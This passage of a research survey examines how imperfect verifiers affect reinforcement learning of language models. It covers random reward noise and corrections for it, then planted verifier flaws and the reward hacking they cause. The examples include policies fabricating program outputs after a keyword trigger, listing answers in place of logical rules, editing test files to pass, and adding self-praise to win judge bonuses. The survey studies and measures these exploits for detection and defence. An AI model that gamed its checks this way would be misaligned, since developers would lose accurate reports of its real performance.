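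Here η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can be negative, so p falls towards 0 if J is positive, stays where it is if J is zero, and rises towards 1 if J is negative. Noise that leaves J positive therefore changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. By their estimate, a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. A policy that never answers a problem correctly stays at p = 1 under any verifier, because training has no correct answers to reinforce.

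Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping unit test verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems. The table shows its accuracy after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
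| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning matches the theory. None of the noisy runs caught up with the clean one, but the runs were too short to show whether they eventually would.

At a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The σ in Rad and colleagues' formula explains this better than the late-training result they connect it to, which predicts the opposite order. When 12.8 percent of answers are correct, the verifier with only false negatives rewards about 4 percent of outputs, and σ is 0.19. The verifier with only false positives rewards 74 percent, and σ is 0.44. Dividing by σ makes the training signal from the first verifier 2.3 times as strong as the signal from the second, so models can learn at very different speeds from two verifiers with the same J.

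### Training with flipped rewards

In other experiments, policies tolerated even more noise. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the reward of every answer to a random share of the questions. With rewards reversed on 40 percent of questions, J is only 0.2, but the model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent without noise. Training collapsed at 50 percent, where J is zero.

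Lv and colleagues then stopped checking answers and instead rewarded the policy for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21 percent, then declined as the policy learned to keep reconsidering its answers until it ran out of space. They conclude that the model had already learned to reason before this training, and that the training mainly brought the ability out.

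The phrase experiment makes the result with 40 percent of rewards flipped less impressive. Correct rewards scored 5.6 points higher than the phrases did, and the flipped rewards scored only 1.8 points higher. These are peak scores on 500 problems, so the differences are imprecise, but the noise may have removed most of the benefit of checking answers.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems, rewarding each program for the share of three unit tests it passed. When they reversed all the test results for a random 20 percent of groups, the score late in training stayed within one point of the clean run's 89.0. At 30 percent it was two points lower, and from 40 percent it dropped substantially. With only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting, the true effect at 20 percent could range from a loss of 2.9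 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing every reward in a group flips the sign of each advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times its value without errors, or 0.4 times when p is 30 percent.

Flipping the rewards of single outputs did more harm. At a rate of 10 percent, it lowered the best scores of two models by nearly four points, though each had only one or two runs. Lv and colleagues had expected such flips only to slow training. Dividing by the standard deviation probably contributes to the damage. If eight outputs are all correct, the group should produce no update, and reversing all eight rewards still produces none, but reversing one gives that correct output an advantage of −2.6.

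Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language-model judges that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 90.0 with the real tests, 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The smaller judge did far more harm than randomly flipping 30 percent of groups. These are single runs, and they don't show whether the number of errors or their pattern caused the drop.

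### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows a verifier's error rates can undo the scaling. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. Their "backward" correction turns the observed reward into one that is right on average. The standard formula for this is

corrected reward = (r − f) / J

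With f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, an accepted output gets 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.14. Correct outputs, which the verifier accepts 80 percent of the time, average 1, and wrong outputs, which it accepts 10 percent of the time, average 0, as they would with an exact oracle. The correction does not identify which verdicts were wrong.

The other correction, called "forward," converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise. Cai and colleagues estimated the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that the rules had rejected.

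In ordinary GRPO the formula has no effect by itself, because the normalisation cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of its noise-free value. In Dr. GRPO the formula divides the update by J, and Egashira and colleagues say that the correction by Cai and colleagues effectively changes the learning rate.

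The correction improved most of the policies that El Mansouri and colleagues trained. They also applied it to existing reward models, after estimating each model's error rates on a sample of correct answers, half of which they had corrupted. With one reward model, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 52.5 to 59.2 percent. The estimates could be misleading in a longer run, since a policy's own mistakes may look different from correct answers with altered numbers.

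### Losses that remain

With a KL penalty, noise can lower final accuracy as well as slow learning, because it weakens the reward signal while the penalty's strength stays fixed. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the policy settles at a strictly lower accuracy, however long it trains. Rad and colleagues find the same effect when they add a penalty to their formula, but they ran their experiments without one.

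The table shows accuracy in uncorrected Dr. GRPO runs by El Mansouri and colleagues. The false positive and false negative rates were 0.1 and 0.2 in the middle column and 0.3 and 0.4 in the last.

| Policy and test | No noise | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
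| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

The same error rates lowered one policy's score by less than two points and another's by nearly thirteen, so J alone predicts the loss poorly. Gupta and Joshi think the set-up explains part of the loss. The runs had a fixed length and did not use clipping, a limit on how much one update can change the probability of an output. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the noisy result by about six points.

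More compute does not necessarily close the gap. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that the harm from noise persisted in two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K even when the policy generated many more outputs per problem. This only partly tests the theory, because extra outputs mainly make each step less random, while Rad and colleagues' formula requires more steps.

One of the models Lv and colleagues trained contradicts the theory more directly. Gupta and Joshi point out that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30 percent of questions were flipped. J was still 0.4, and at that value the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues blame the model's weak reasoning. The mean-field formula also leaves out the randomness of individual updates, and a policy with few correct answers to reinforce may be pushed in the wrong direction before the errors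 average out.

### Wrong answer keys

Random flips imitate a wrong answer key poorly, because a wrong key produces the same mistake every time. Zhu and Kang (2026) make this criticism of Lv and colleagues in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. If the key is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer, so m is 1 and J for that problem is −f. That value is negative if the policy sometimes gives the key's wrong answer, even if J is positive on average over all problems.

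An earlier team replaced a dataset's answer keys with wrong answers generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that the model still learned well from them. Zhu and Kang rechecked these keys using GPT-5 Pro, an equivalence checker, a language-model judge and manual inspection, and removed the 16.4 percent that were correct or doubtful. When they trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems, it scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than it did with correct keys, and no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box.

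The policy earned more reward with the wrong keys than with the correct ones, because it only had to repeat its own typical mistakes. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* argues more generally that a wrong label affects training only to the extent that the policy can produce outputs matching it. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, however, using random numbers as keys pushed accuracy below that of the untrained model, although by this argument they should have had little effect. Presumably the few matches rewarded lucky guesses.

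Neither the forward correction of Cai and colleagues nor the other improved algorithms did noticeably better than ordinary GRPO when half the answer keys were wrong. The correction assumes that error rates are the same for every problem, which is not true when some keys are wrong. Zhu and Kang also corrected 372 of 600 human-labelled examples of turning questions into database queries. Training on the original labels gave 5 to 12 percent lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

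However, their results also support a moderate case for tolerating errors, since accuracy dropped by only 1.5 percent when 10 percent of the answer keys were wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models still generalised when nearly all keys were the model's most frequent wrong answers, while Llama models earned high rewards but did poorly on new problems. An automatic verifier decided which answers were wrong, so some of those keys may have been right too.

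### Why random rewards helped some models

Some Qwen models improve even when the reward is random. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 21.4 points on MATH-500 in this case, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. A random reward has a J of zero, so the improvement cannot come from information in the verdicts.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes much of Qwen2.5's improvement from random rewards to contaminated test data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its beginning 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model that gained little or nothing from random rewards. The paper therefore introduces a test of freshly generated calculations that no model could have memorised. It adds that an unsuitable prompt format probably made the untrained Qwen model look worse than it was. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes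 that random rewards lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a different explanation. Clipping combined with random rewards makes a policy's outputs less varied, which can help if its most common answers are good. The paper argues that its training problems were not among Qwen's listed training sources, but Qwen could still have seen the test problems. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), random and wrong rewards helped only where the model was already good at the task, and the paper considers this existing ability more important than contamination alone. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also concludes that random rewards can reinforce useful behaviour a model already has.

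These explanations are compatible, since a memorised answer is also one the model can already produce. They all attribute the gains from random rewards to the policy, so those gains are not evidence that training tolerates bad verifiers. The same caution applies to the result of Lv and colleagues, who also tested a Qwen model on MATH-500.

### Errors that the policy can influence

The derivation of J assumes that f and m stay the same whatever the policy writes. Suppose a verifier accepts every wrong output that contains a certain phrase and rejects all other wrong outputs. If a tenth of wrong outputs contain the phrase at first, f is 0.1. With m at 0.2, J is 0.7, as in the example with random errors. But a wrong output with the phrase always gets a reward of 1, while a correct output gets 0.8 on average, so training favours the phrase over correct answers. Once every wrong output contains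 the phrase, f is 1 and J has fallen to −0.2. The case for tolerating verifier errors holds only if those errors do not depend on anything the policy can control.

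## Which errors a policy learns to exploit on small tasks with a known answer

Ordinary training runs make it hard to tell which of a verifier's errors a policy has learned to use. A language-model judge usually has several weaknesses at once. Researchers also tend to measure the policy's true performance with another model, which makes mistakes of its own. Several teams have therefore moved to small tasks where a short program can compute the right answer. Their method has four steps:

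1. Choose a task with an exact oracle.
2. Plant one known flaw in a copy of the oracle.
3. Train the policy only on the flawed copy's scores.
4. Score every output with the true oracle as well, and keep those scores out of the training.

A control run uses the unflawed oracle as the reward. It differs from the run with the flawed oracle only in the flaw, so any difference in outcome larger than the usual variation between runs must come from the flaw. Researchers can then alter the flaw slightly and see whether the outcome changes, which they can't do with a weakness they happened to find in an existing judge.

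The fourth step is necessary because no one can detect the damage from the flawed scores. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this by comparing two possible definitions of a correct answer, one under which everything the verifier accepts is correct and another under which some of it is wrong. The policy receives the same rewards either way, so the outputs, rewards and weight updates are statistically identical, and no analysis of them can tell the two cases apart. The proof assumes that the training record holds no other information about correctness.

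In one experiment, a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint in which the last two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could pass by copying the hint. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the answers to new prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

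### Adding decimals with a flawed verifier

Egashira and colleagues used the method to compare many flaws on the same task, adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers. Their two main policies, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, began by solving about a fifth of the problems. The planted errors were of four kinds:

- random errors, which reverse a fixed share of the verdicts on right or on wrong answers;
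- format errors, which reject correct answers that contain a certain LaTeX bracket, or in another version those that lack it;
- tolerance errors, which accept any answer within 10 or 100 percent of the truth;
- keyword errors, which accept any output containing a chosen word.

After 500 training steps, they tested each policy on 500 new problems. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct.

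| Verifier used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact oracle | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random, accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random, rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers with the bracket | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects answers without the bracket | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers within 100% | 66.9 | 50.8 |
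| Accepts outputs with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts outputs with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues sort these outcomes into three groups. In a delay, the true reward rises more slowly than with the oracle but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it levels off well below the oracle run. In a collapse, it eventually falls. Random errors and false negatives caused delays. Tolerance errors and "Certainly" caused plateaus, and "python" caused a collapse. The pattern held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model in runs half as long.

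"Delay" understates the harm in some of these results. OLMo ended 13.5 points below the oracle run when the verifier randomly rejected half of its correct answers, and the table doesn't show that it would have caught up. Still, the planted keyword did far more damage than much more frequent random errors. The false positive rate in the "python" runs was very low at the start, so that verifier would have had a nearly perfect J, the measure that predicts the effect of random errors.

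Policies can also learn to avoid a verifier's error. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first included almost all of them. Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic. OLMo confused the language-detection program by adding repetitive English words. Both policies learned late, but neither collapsed, because only correct answers could earn a reward.

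### Why one keyword did more harm than another

The policies adopted a whole style of answer in which the keyword was common, rather than just adding the keyword to their usual answers. For the problem 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, the policy trained with "Certainly" opened with that word, worked through the two steps and reached the right result, 79.637. The policy trained with "python" wrote a short, correct program that was never run, then made up its output, which ended in −33.05.

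Once every output in a group contains the keyword, training no longer favours correct answers. The policy keeps whatever behaviour it learned along with the keyword. "Certainly" tended to come before a worked calculation, and "python" tended to come before an invented result.

The difference is even clearer when a policy gets 16 attempts at each problem. The Qwen policy trained with "Certainly" could still do the arithmetic, though less reliably. It solved 90.0 percent of the problems at least once, almost as many as the policy trained with the oracle (91.0 percent). The "python" policy had almost stopped doing the arithmetic and solved only 4.0 percent, compared with 86.2 percent for the untrained model.

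The plateau also overstates how much Qwen learned. The untrained model got 20.6 percent right when sampled at a temperature of 1, the setting used in training, but 53.3 percent at a temperature of 0.6. (Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is.) Much of the rise to 64.3 percent could therefore come from less random outputs rather than better arithmetic. This matters less for OLMo, which reached only 28.3 percent at the lower temperature.

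### Conditional advantage

To measure whether a trigger goes together with good or bad answers, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage. They compute each output's advantage from the oracle's rewards and then average over the outputs that contain the trigger t:

C(t) = (sum of the oracle advantages of outputs containing t) / (number of outputs containing t)

Suppose a policy writes four answers to each of two problems:

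| Problem | True verdict | Oracle advantage | Keyword in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | +1 | "Certainly" |
| 1 | Correct | +1 | "Certainly" |
| 1 | Wrong | −1 | "python" |
| 1 | Wrong | −1 | None |
| 2 | Correct | +1.73 | None |
| 2 | Wrong | −0.58 | "Certainly" |
| 2 | Wrong | −0.58 | "python" |
| 2 | Wrong | −0.58 | None |

The conditional advantage of "Certainly" is (1 + 1 − 0.58) / 3 = 0.47, so outputs with it are better than the average for their problem. The conditional advantage of "python" is (−1 − 0.58) / 2 = −0.79, so outputs with it are worse than average. The calculation needs only a sample of outputs and an oracle, so it can be done before training with the flawed verifier.

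Egashira and colleagues tested the idea with three-word phrases as triggers. They chose 51 phrases that appeared in 5 to 15 percent of OLMo's outputs before training, 29 with a positive conditional advantage and 22 with a negative one, and trained a separate policy for each. Four of the phrases show the main pattern:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of outputs at the start | Final true reward |
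|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Both phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus, whether they were common or rare at the start. Correct answers often contain such a phrase, so the phrase and the undeserved rewards for it become more common as the policy improves. The phrases with a negative conditional advantage had very different effects from one another. The policy that could earn a reward with "reason step by", a phrase from the prompt, ended up repeating the prompt over and over instead of answering. The policy trained with "let me verify" stopped using the phrase and learned to add.

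The flawed verifier accepts every output containing "let me verify", so training never directly discourages the phrase. But the phrase appears in 5.9 percent of outputs, so if it is equally likely in each, about 78 percent of groups of four don't contain it. In those groups, training reinforces ordinary correct answers, which rarely include the phrase. With "reason step by" as the trigger, only 58 percent of groups lack it. Presumably the policy then receives undeserved rewards often enough to learn to use the trigger faster than it learns to solve the task.

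Gupta and Joshi summarise these results by saying that the drop in accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. The four examples do not fit this rule, because the final reward neither rises nor falls steadily with the product. The product is −0.017 for "reason step by" (final reward 0.02), −0.008 for "let me verify" (0.89), 0.011 for "add the first" (0.72) and 0.033 for "to the result" (0.68). A negative conditional advantage seems to lead to one of two opposite outcomes, and the initial frequency helps determine which.

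Conditional advantage is also less useful for single words. Egashira and colleagues chose phrases partly because single tokens showed a less consistent trend. The keyword "python" was so rare and unhelpful that it should have faded away, by the reasoning applied to "let me verify", but it caused the worst collapse.

### A stricter verifier with worse results

A verifier can accept fewer wrong answers and still be worse to train with. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepts near misses on both sides of the exact answer and made two one-sided versions. Both still accepted the exact answer, but one accepted only near misses that were too high, and the other only those that were too low. Both led to worse policies than the two-sided verifier, especially with OLMo.

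One-sided rewards may push a policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate. The two-sided verifier accepts a range centered on the true answer, so a policy that makes small errors in both directions is safest aiming at the true answer. Suppose instead that the true answer is 79.637 and the verifier accepts only the upper half of a 10 percent tolerance, from 79.637 to 87.60. The safest aim is then about 83.6, because a policy that aims at the true answer and lands slightly low gets no reward.

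A flaw that works only some of the time does much less harm. When "python" triggered a false acceptance in 80 percent of cases instead of all of them, neither policy collapsed permanently. Qwen's true reward fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50 percent, both policies learned almost as well as with the oracle. A likely reason is that a wrong answer with "python" earns as much as a correct one only if the keyword always works. At 80 percent, the wrong answer earns 0.8 on average while the correct one still earns 1, so training can recover.

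### Using the true verifier some of the time

Developers whose accurate verifier takes a lot of resources to run might use it for a few steps and a less demanding one for the rest. Egashira and colleagues tested this by switching to the oracle at regular intervals. For errors that cause plateaus, using the oracle at one step in ten turned the plateau into a delay. For the "python" error, one in ten only slowed the collapse. The policy escaped collapse when every second step used the oracle, but that only halves the number of oracle steps.

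In most of these runs, the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted every output, so the policy learned only from the oracle steps. Its answers improved even though the flawed verifier's false positive rate rose to nearly 100 percent.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a flaw less artificial than the keywords, in a checker for logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, for example by colour and length, and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A correct rule can be worded in many ways, so the checker runs the rule on the trains in the puzzle and tests only whether it gives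 the right labels.

A list of the eastbound trains by name also passes this test, although it explains nothing. Some models wrote such lists directly. Others phrased them to look like rules, for instance that a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1, or another specific car, and so on through the list.

Helff and colleagues detect both versions by renaming. They give every train and car a new name, keep the colours and other attributes, and run the same rule again. "Has a red car" still produces the right labels, while a rule that mentions "train0" fails because no train has that name any more. An output that passes the original check and fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut. The second check is stricter but still imperfect, because a rule that described each eastbound train by all the attributes of its cars would pass without being any more general than a list.

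The models attempted 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The table gives results for the two hardest levels. The last column shows how often each model found a rule that also passed the renamed check.

| Model | Shortcuts, medium | Shortcuts, hard | Solved, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 14 | 18 | 23% |
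| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1% |

On the hard puzzles, the original checker would have given GPT-5 nano a score of about 77 percent instead of 3 percent. All the models together took about 40 shortcuts on the easier half of the puzzles and about 460 on the harder half.

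Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, since the models trained without it took none. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models took no shortcuts even though all three were trained with RLVR. The third, OLMo-3.1, differs from OLMo-3 mainly in having had more reinforcement learning, which fits their conclusion, but it took only 13 shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles.

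Their training experiment is better evidence of a cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles, one with the original checker as the reward and one with the renamed check. With the original checker as the reward, the scores from both checks rose together until about step 250. The original checker's score then kept rising while the renamed check's score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. With the renamed check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero throughout. They ran each condition only once, but the divergence was large, and the policy learned the shortcut without anyone planting a keyword for it.

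### A test that the policy can change

In the first two sets of experiments, the policy could influence the verdict only through its answer. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), it can also alter the test. The policy must combine given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. It returns its solution together with the files that state and test the problem, so it can also pass by changing those files. A separate program checks the solution against the original puzzle, but the result is not used in the training reward.

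When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle, even though cheating would have earned the same reward.

The six models behaved differently when they were first trained on worked examples, a common way to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The examples came from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues kept every example that passed the test, as developers often do, and about 1.2 percent of the 15,599 examples were cheats. The models hardly ever cheated immediately after this training. But during reinforcement learning, two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters cheated in most of their outputs, peaking at 80 to 90 percent, and their true reward fell. The smaller models cheated much less, and Llama-3.1-8B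 almost never did.

They then varied the share of cheats while keeping the number of examples at 2,000. Three small models began to cheat earlier when cheats made up 10 or 20 percent of the examples than when they made up 5 percent. In the two Qwen models among them, cheating also levelled off at a higher rate. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80 percent with all three mixtures, including the 5 percent mixture, which contained only 100 cheats. It had cheated in fewer than 20 percent of outputs after training on the larger dataset, which contained roughly 190. The share of cheating examples therefore seems to matter more than their number, though the two datasets also differed in size.

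The cheating examples influenced how models cheated on the puzzle as well as how often. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had seen these examples, relied almost entirely on one way of passing the test. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone used a different one. After the training, some models also exploited the visible tests more often in unrelated programming tasks, where the way to cheat was different.

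Removing the cheats from the examples before training kept the 7-billion-parameter model's cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning. It also gave the highest true reward, about 0.78, of any remedy Khalifa and colleagues tried. Removing the cheats requires an exact oracle, but only once and on a fixed set of examples.

### Reach, benefit and timing

These experiments suggest that a policy learns to exploit an error if it can produce the trigger, the trigger earns more reward than an honest attempt, and the policy is rewarded for it before honest attempts become reliable.

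*Reach*

How much harm a verifier's flaw does can depend on the policy being trained. When Egashira and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, the "python" flaw had no effect because the policy never wrote the word. They also tried accepting any output whose length fell within a certain range. Most of these flaws caused only a delay, since the policy had trouble hitting the range. The most harmful range was around 300 tokens, the length that answers tend towards in ordinary training.

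A search finds wrong answers that a checker accepts almost at once if those answers are already within its reach. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) planted bugs in simple checkers and searched a fixed pool of answer templates for high rewards. With a flawed mathematics checker, the search reached an average reward of 0.967, but a stricter checker accepted only 15.4 percent of the chosen answers. In 94 of 100 separate trials, two queries were enough to find an exploit. Because the pool contained exploitable answers from the start, these results don't show how easily a language model would come up with them. Natural flaws can be hard to reach. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that gaps in ordinary unit tests raised the training reward but left accuracy on other tests unchanged.

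*Benefit*

A policy gains the most from exploiting an error when it seldom earns reward honestly. This fits the finding that shortcuts are concentrated on hard puzzles, and that GPT-5 nano relies on them. But a lack of skill can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 mini both solved more of the hard puzzles and took more shortcuts when it had more room to reason. Longer reasoning probably helps a model find shortcuts as well as the rule.

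Greater skill at the start doesn't guarantee a better result. Tolerance errors made the instruction-tuned model collapse, whereas the base models had only plateaued. The collapse disappeared only when the tolerance was as small as 0.01 percent. Egashira and colleagues think this is because the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them provided little signal for improvement.

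*Timing*

The initial share of wrong answers among those a verifier accepts can determine whether accuracy rises or falls during training. Moya and colleagues show this in a simplified simulation where the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. When 10 percent of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, accuracy rose throughout. At 30 percent it rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell from the beginning. The verifier reward rose in all three cases. Accuracy can fall while reward rises because accuracy is the share of answers accepted multiplied by the share of those that are correct. For example, if acceptance rises from 50 to 70 percent while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 30 to 60 percent, accuracy drops from 35 to 28 percent.

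Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured when a policy starts to exploit flaws planted in a language-model judge. Their reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They used the ordinary judge's score as a proxy for the truth, so this set-up lacks an exact oracle. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and task, starting between steps 68 and 478.

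They compared these times with an odds ratio, which is closely related to conditional advantage. It divides the odds that a successful output has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If 10 percent of successful outputs and 20 percent of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.1 / 0.9) / (0.2 / 0.8) = 0.44. Over the first 60 steps, the two runs with the latest starts, at steps 478 and 460, had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57. The three runs with ratios above 0.9 had starts before step 120. Six runs are too few to establish a general law, but the direction agrees with the phrase experiments, where triggers that accompanied correct answers spread even when they were rare.

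Policies seem to find errors linked with success sooner, but these errors also seem to do less damage, because the policy keeps giving good answers along with the trigger. Errors linked with failure are more dangerous if the policy ever adopts them, and they can take much longer to appear. A 200-step trial run would have missed three of the six exploits that Wang and colleagues observed, and it would have ended before the logic-puzzle policy began to list its answers.

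## Whether a flawed verifier can be recognised before or during training

A short trial run is an unreliable test of a verifier, because an exploit may take hundreds of steps to appear. Before training, developers can also run the verifier on outputs whose quality they already know and see where it goes wrong. During training, they can watch for signs that the reward no longer reflects the outputs' actual quality.

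### An exact score for explanations

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tried the first option on a task where a program can compute how good an explanation is. The task uses access rules like those that decide whether an AI agent may send an email or open a file. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role, the recipient's domain and whether the message contains passwords. These can combine in 124,416 ways, and an ordered list of rules allows or blocks each combination. The policy model sees the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

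There are so few combinations that a program can try them all. A set of features is *sufficient* if their values determine the decision whatever the other features are. It is a *minimal sufficient reason* if removing any one feature would make it no longer sufficient. For example, if the only rule blocks messages that contain passwords and go to a public domain, the only minimal sufficient reason for blocking a message consists of those two features.

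A fixed program lists the features that an explanation cites, and the exact reward is

precision = relevant features cited / all features cited

recall = the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation cites

exact reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal reason. Explanations lose points if they are too long or state the wrong decision.

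The table applies this to three explanations of the blocked message and adds three flawed verifiers. The sufficiency verifier scores an explanation by the share of requests with the cited values that get the same decision. (This assumes that half of all messages with passwords go to public domains.) The decision-only verifier rewards any explanation that states the right decision, and the last verifier always scores 0.3 too low.

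| Features cited | Exact reward | Sufficiency | Decision only | 0.3 too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both relevant ones | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Only the passwords | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Both, plus six irrelevant ones | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| **Selection error** | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Average gap** | – | +0.14 | +0.31 | −0.30 |

The selection error is the chance that a verifier scores the worse of two outputs higher, with a tie counting as half. The sufficiency verifier ranks the first two explanations correctly, ties the first and third, and scores the third above the second, so its selection error is (0 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5. The average gap is the mean of the verifier's score minus the exact reward. Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if the gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

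A verifier that always scores 0.3 too low has a large gap but no selection error. It would do no harm in GRPO, because GRPO only compares outputs within a group.

### Seven flawed verifiers and four outcomes

Arunkumar and colleagues built seven flawed verifiers, each with one fault in the calculation of the exact reward:

- *decision only* ignores the reasons;
- *sufficiency* ignores padding with irrelevant features;
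- *recall only* uses recall without precision;
- *noise* randomly changes whether each feature counts as cited, with a probability of 5, 15 or 30 percent;
- *coarse categories* treats related features as one;
- *outdated rules* lacks one of the access rules;
- *language-model judge* uses Claude Haiku to list the cited features.

They measured each verifier's selection error and gap on prepared explanations, which requires no policy. Then they trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps with each verifier and separately computed the exact reward of every output. Before training, the policy's true reward was 0.731 on 96 requests governed by rule lists that it never trained on. Where the table gives two final values, each comes from a separate run.

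| Verifier | Selection error | Average gap | Final true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | Improvement |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | Padding |
| Decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | Learning stops |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | Weaker learning |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | Weaker learning |
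| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | Weaker learning |
| Coarse categories | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | Little harm |
| Outdated rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | Little harm |
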